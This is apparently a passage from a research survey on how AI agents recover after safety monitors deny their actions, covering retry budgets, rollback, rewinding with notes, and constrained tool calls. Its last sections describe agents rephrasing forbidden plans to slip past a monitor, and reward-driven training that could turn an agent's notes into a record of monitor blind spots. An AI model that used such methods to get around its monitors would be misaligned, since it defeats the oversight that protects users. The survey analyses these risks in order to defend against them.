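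Agents that give up after a denial can be required to try again within a limit, as the OSGuard benchmark does with its retry budget. If each new proposal has an independent 50% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved rises to 87.5% with three attempts and nearly 100% with ten. But when a guard misapplies its policy, as Policy-Guard did with the approved refund, the chance of approval is close to zero and a larger budget only wastes time. Auto mode's limit of three denials in a row is more useful in that case because it then hands the decision to a person, who can overrule the classifier.

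### Why the recovery rates can't be ranked

It would be easy to conclude that agents recover from 9% of LeanGuard's denials and 92% of Tool-Guard's. The two figures count different things:

| Study | What it starts from | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | Each different action that the monitor denied | The same action later runs, after the agent meets the missing requirement | 9.1% with reasons, 5.5% without |
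| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | Each conversation with at least one block | The conversation ends in the expected safe state | 91.7% and 64.6% |
| Ahad and colleagues | Each blocked proposal, sorted by whether the user had authorized it | The user gets the authorized result | 12 of 13 after correct blocks, 0 of 9 after mistaken ones |
| *AgentGuard* | Every run, with no blocks involved | No bad action, and all feasible legitimate work finished | 35.0% |

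The same runs can produce very different rates. For example, a monitor might deny two different actions in each of 100 conversations, or 200 actions in total. In 20 conversations, the agent meets the missing requirement for one of its denied actions, takes that action and finishes the task. In 40, it finishes by taking a different, permitted action. In 30, it stops without doing harm, and stopping counts as the safe state. In the last 10, it does something harmful.

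The agent recovered 20 of 200 denied actions, or 10%, by LeanGuard's measure. Under TACT-Bench's measure, 90 of the 100 conversations reached a safe state. If recovery means finishing the legitimate part of the task without the harm, the rate is 60%, assuming the 30 conversations in which the agent stopped also had a legitimate part to finish. If they didn't, they are excluded and the rate is 60 out of 70, or about 86%.

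The two studies also tested different agents. LeanGuard's overall figure averages models of very different ability. When denials came with reasons, the smallest model recovered 5 of 276 denied actions (1.8%), while the largest recovered 10 of 58 (17%). Most of the models in TACT-Bench are larger still, so even with identical definitions, part of any gap in results would come from the models rather than the guards.

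## Restoring an earlier state and planning again

By the time a monitor denies an action, the agent has usually done part of the job. The database agent in the earlier example had moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer records when it tried to turn off the backups. Its context still contains the plan to turn them off, and the records are split between two tables. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats the agent's context and the outside world as separate states. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world.

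Repairing only the context or only the database causes new problems. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a system only adds a correction to the context, the older text around it may contradict the correction. If the system restores only the database, the agent may carry on as if it had moved 6,000 records when the new table is empty.

In most of the research on this kind of recovery, the agent had made an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong move in a puzzle, and no safety mechanism had intervened.

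### Which steps an agent can undo

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to reverse their effects:

| Kind of action | Example | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Nothing to do |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete it |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | No remedy |

*POLAR* (2026) traces the idea of compensation to the "saga", a database pattern from 1987. In recent versions for agents, a system prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails.

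Researchers can disagree about which category an action belongs to. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained a patient's records. The stricter view suits safety blocks better, since many exist to prevent disclosures.

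Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Of the 536 agent tools they labeled, 203 change something. They judged 115 of those 203 irreversible (57%) and only 31 exactly restorable (15%). These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help and agreed with about half of the labels. In most of the disagreements, the reviewer rated the tool as harder to undo.

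Even a working undo command can erase other people's work. In one test in *Task-State Governance* (2026), an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's change every time, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it. In another test, a contributor saved a newer version of a project after the agent had saved its own. The usual undo command removed the contributor's version from the project's main line and left the agent's in place. The paper therefore recommends showing users which effects a rollback can't reverse.

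Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back to go when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. The agent should return to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions. The cost has two parts:

$$\text{cost} = C_{\text{compensation}} + C_{\text{wasted work}}$$

An agent should go back to the earliest step that conflicts with the new information. Going back further means undoing and redoing more steps than necessary, and stopping short leaves the conflict in place. Suppose an agent books flights at step 3 and a hotel at step 7, and at step 12 the user rules out that hotel. The agent should keep the flights and redo everything from step 7. In tests on simulated tasks such as travel planning, this rule gave results about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. However well the agent plans,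 it still has to deal with the effects of steps already taken. Developers can reduce those effects by adding ways to cancel actions, or by leaving irreversible steps until the end.

If a monitor blocks an action before it runs, there may be no external change to undo. None of the 6,000 moves conflicts with keeping the backups on, so the database agent only needs to drop the blocked plan and continue with the next record. This makes an early block easier to recover from than an error the agent discovers later, when other steps already depend on it.

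### Rewinding with a note about what went wrong

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to return to an earlier point during a task. Their method, ReTRAIL, works like this:

1. The agent requests a rewind when it judges that its current path won't lead anywhere. A controller can also start one after a clear failure, such as hitting a mine in Minesweeper.
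2. While the failed steps are still in its context, the agent writes a short note on what it tried, what it learned and what to avoid.
3. The software restores the environment to an earlier checkpoint. For some tasks it loads a saved copy. For others it restarts the task and repeats the recorded actions, which works only if the same actions always have the same results.
4. The software removes the failed steps from the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. In most of the tasks, the conversation up to the checkpoint stays. In one, the software rebuilds the context from the instructions, the current observation, the available commands and the notes.

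Rewinding doesn't restore the agent's budget. Each trial allows 60 model calls, including those that write notes.

The training rewards a note according to how much more progress the agent makes after the rewind ($v^+$) than it made on the abandoned path ($v^-$):

$$r = v^+ - v^-$$

If the abandoned path met two of a task's five goals and the new one meets four, the reward is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

The researchers tested the method on Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and two text simulations, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). These are the trained model's success rates:

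| Task | No rewinding | Rewinding within one attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

An attempt ends at the first irreversible failure, so the last column includes the benefit of extra attempts. But the notes account for much of the improvement on Minesweeper. When the researchers replaced them with the raw record of the failed steps, success with three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7% on Minesweeper and from 93.7% to 87.2% on Sokoban.

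Rewinding alone made little difference. Before any training, the same model did slightly worse on all four tasks when it could rewind, averaging 12.5% instead of 13.1%. Several models trained by other methods also did slightly worse with rewinding.

Minesweeper suits this method unusually well, because an agent that hits a mine and rewinds knows where the mine is. An agent can't learn this way from a leaked file or a mistaken payment. Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a benchmark to an earlier state doesn't mean an agent can reverse its actions in the real world.

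In Yu and colleagues' system, when an agent asks to rewind, a reviewing model first decides whether the current path is still promising. If it isn't, the system looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives they tested.

After a rewind, the system keeps notes on the goal, facts about the environment, earlier attempts, and the reasons for the last failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, since the rewind may have made them false. The notes also need to state the conditions under which something failed. For example, "exporting failed because the folder was read-only" leaves open exporting to another folder, whereas "exporting doesn't work" would rule out every export.

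A note can also carry over the result of a safety check that no longer applies. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that removes malicious code from a project and scans it. A rollback then restores the uncleaned project, but the agent's memory still records that the project passed the scan, so the agent may release it.

### Discarding a tool call before it runs

Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works on a much smaller scale. It checks each tool call as the model writes it and is designed to enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order.

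Suppose a customer asks about an order without logging in, and the model starts a call to fetch the order details, writing the tool's name first and then its inputs. If an input has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C discards only that input and the model writes it again. Once the call is complete, a logic solver checks whether the record of earlier actions, with this call added, could still satisfy every rule. Here it can't, because nobody has confirmed the customer's identity. Agent-C discards the whole call, including the tool's name, and the model tries again, perhaps by looking up the customer's email address first.

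This backtracking removes the rejected tokens from the model's context, so less of the abandoned plan can influence the next attempt. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't fully provide. For their models, Agent-C sends the prompt again to get a new call. If the retries run out, the agent receives an error message with possible reasons.

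On simulated customer-service tasks, no agent using Agent-C broke the rules. That is what the design guarantees, provided the developer has written the rules correctly. The more informative result is how many tasks the agents completed within the rules:

| Model and task | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
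| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, shop | 25.5% | 53.3% |

An agent without Agent-C got no credit for a task if it broke a rule along the way, which probably explains part of the gain. Without any guard, Qwen3 32B followed the rules in only 38% of the shop tasks.

To measure the value of backtracking, the researchers ran the smaller Qwen3 8B with and without it. The model completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with backtracking and 36.5% when Agent-C sent the whole prompt again instead. Backtracking also discarded about 18 tokens per model call, compared with 257 when the prompt was resent.

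These tests resemble safety blocks more than the puzzles do, because the rules protect customers' data and money. They don't show what happens when the rules forbid every way of reaching the goal. In that case the model can only use up its retries or do something else.

### Planning again has to be learned

Models usually learn from finished solutions, which leave out the wrong steps. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including those steps in the training data. They first trained a model on correct solutions, then let it explore while an automatic checker marked its mistakes. They turned each failed path into a training example that showed the model where to go back to.

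One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks by moving one block at a time. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 29.4% of the puzzles after training on correct solutions alone and 50.4% after training that included failures and backtracking. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 13 points, but the results table shows 21.

Backtracking during the test explains only a small part of that gain. The new model solved nearly 700 puzzles that the other one didn't, and backtracks helped in just over 11% of them. The extra examples seem mostly to have taught it to choose better moves in the first place. Frequent backtracking isn't enough either, since the untrained model backtracked about 114 times per puzzle and solved none.

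In a second test, the model had to find its way through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position. It often couldn't recognize a wrong turn until several moves later, so backtracking was essential. A smaller model reached the goal 3.8% of the time after training on correct paths and 76.5% of the time after training that included failures. Nearly half of its backtracks returned exactly to the last position before the wrong turn.

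On small Sudoku puzzles, the model did better when the software left a short note about each abandoned path, as ReTRAIL does, because a model with no record of a failure may repeat it. Extra training on failures improved the model's backtracking but usually reduced the number of puzzles it solved, so choosing where to return and choosing what to do next seem to be separate skills.

### From ordinary errors to safety blocks

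In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) blocked a coding agent's action to improve its work rather than to prevent harm. Their system stops the agent's first attempt to change a program, has another model write a repair plan, and lets the agent continue with what it has already learned. When they returned 223 failed runs to a point before that first change and added a plan, 79 succeeded (35%). The system doesn't block a second time, so the agent may then make the same change it first proposed, which a safety monitor can't allow.

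Saving the state before consequential steps and leaving irreversible steps until last should help after a safety block, as they do after a stop for any other reason. A short, specific note about the failed plan should also be more useful than either the full plan or no record of it.

But the notes depend on the agent knowing what went wrong. A Minesweeper agent sees the mine, and the Sudoku checker gives a reason for each rejection. Safety systems often give only a broad category, or no reason at all, so the agent has to guess. It may guess too broadly and give up harmless work, or guess too narrowly and propose the same forbidden thing in different words.

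A safety block may also recur for every similar plan. Unlike a solvable puzzle, where some other path works and it makes sense to keep searching, a blocked task may have no permitted path. Suppose a block is equally likely to mean that the monitor made a mistake, which each new plan has a 60% chance of avoiding, or that the policy forbids the goal altogether. If one new plan is also blocked, the chance that the monitor was mistaken falls from 50% to 29%, then to 14% after two and 6% after three. Repeated blocks are therefore a reason to change from a continuing route to a withholding one, by stopping or asking a person.

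The training methods carry a further risk because ReTRAIL rewards progress after a rewind, however the agent achieves it. An agent trained this way against a safety monitor would receive the same reward for getting a forbidden action past the monitor as for finding a permitted alternative. Its notes could become a record of what the monitor fails to catch. To avoid this, the training would have to penalize the forbidden result however the agent reached it, which requires a way to detect harm that the monitor missed. Puzzles have exact checkers, but Beresnev and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to tasks where checking is weaker, slower or ambiguous. Judging whether an action is harmful often involves all three problems.
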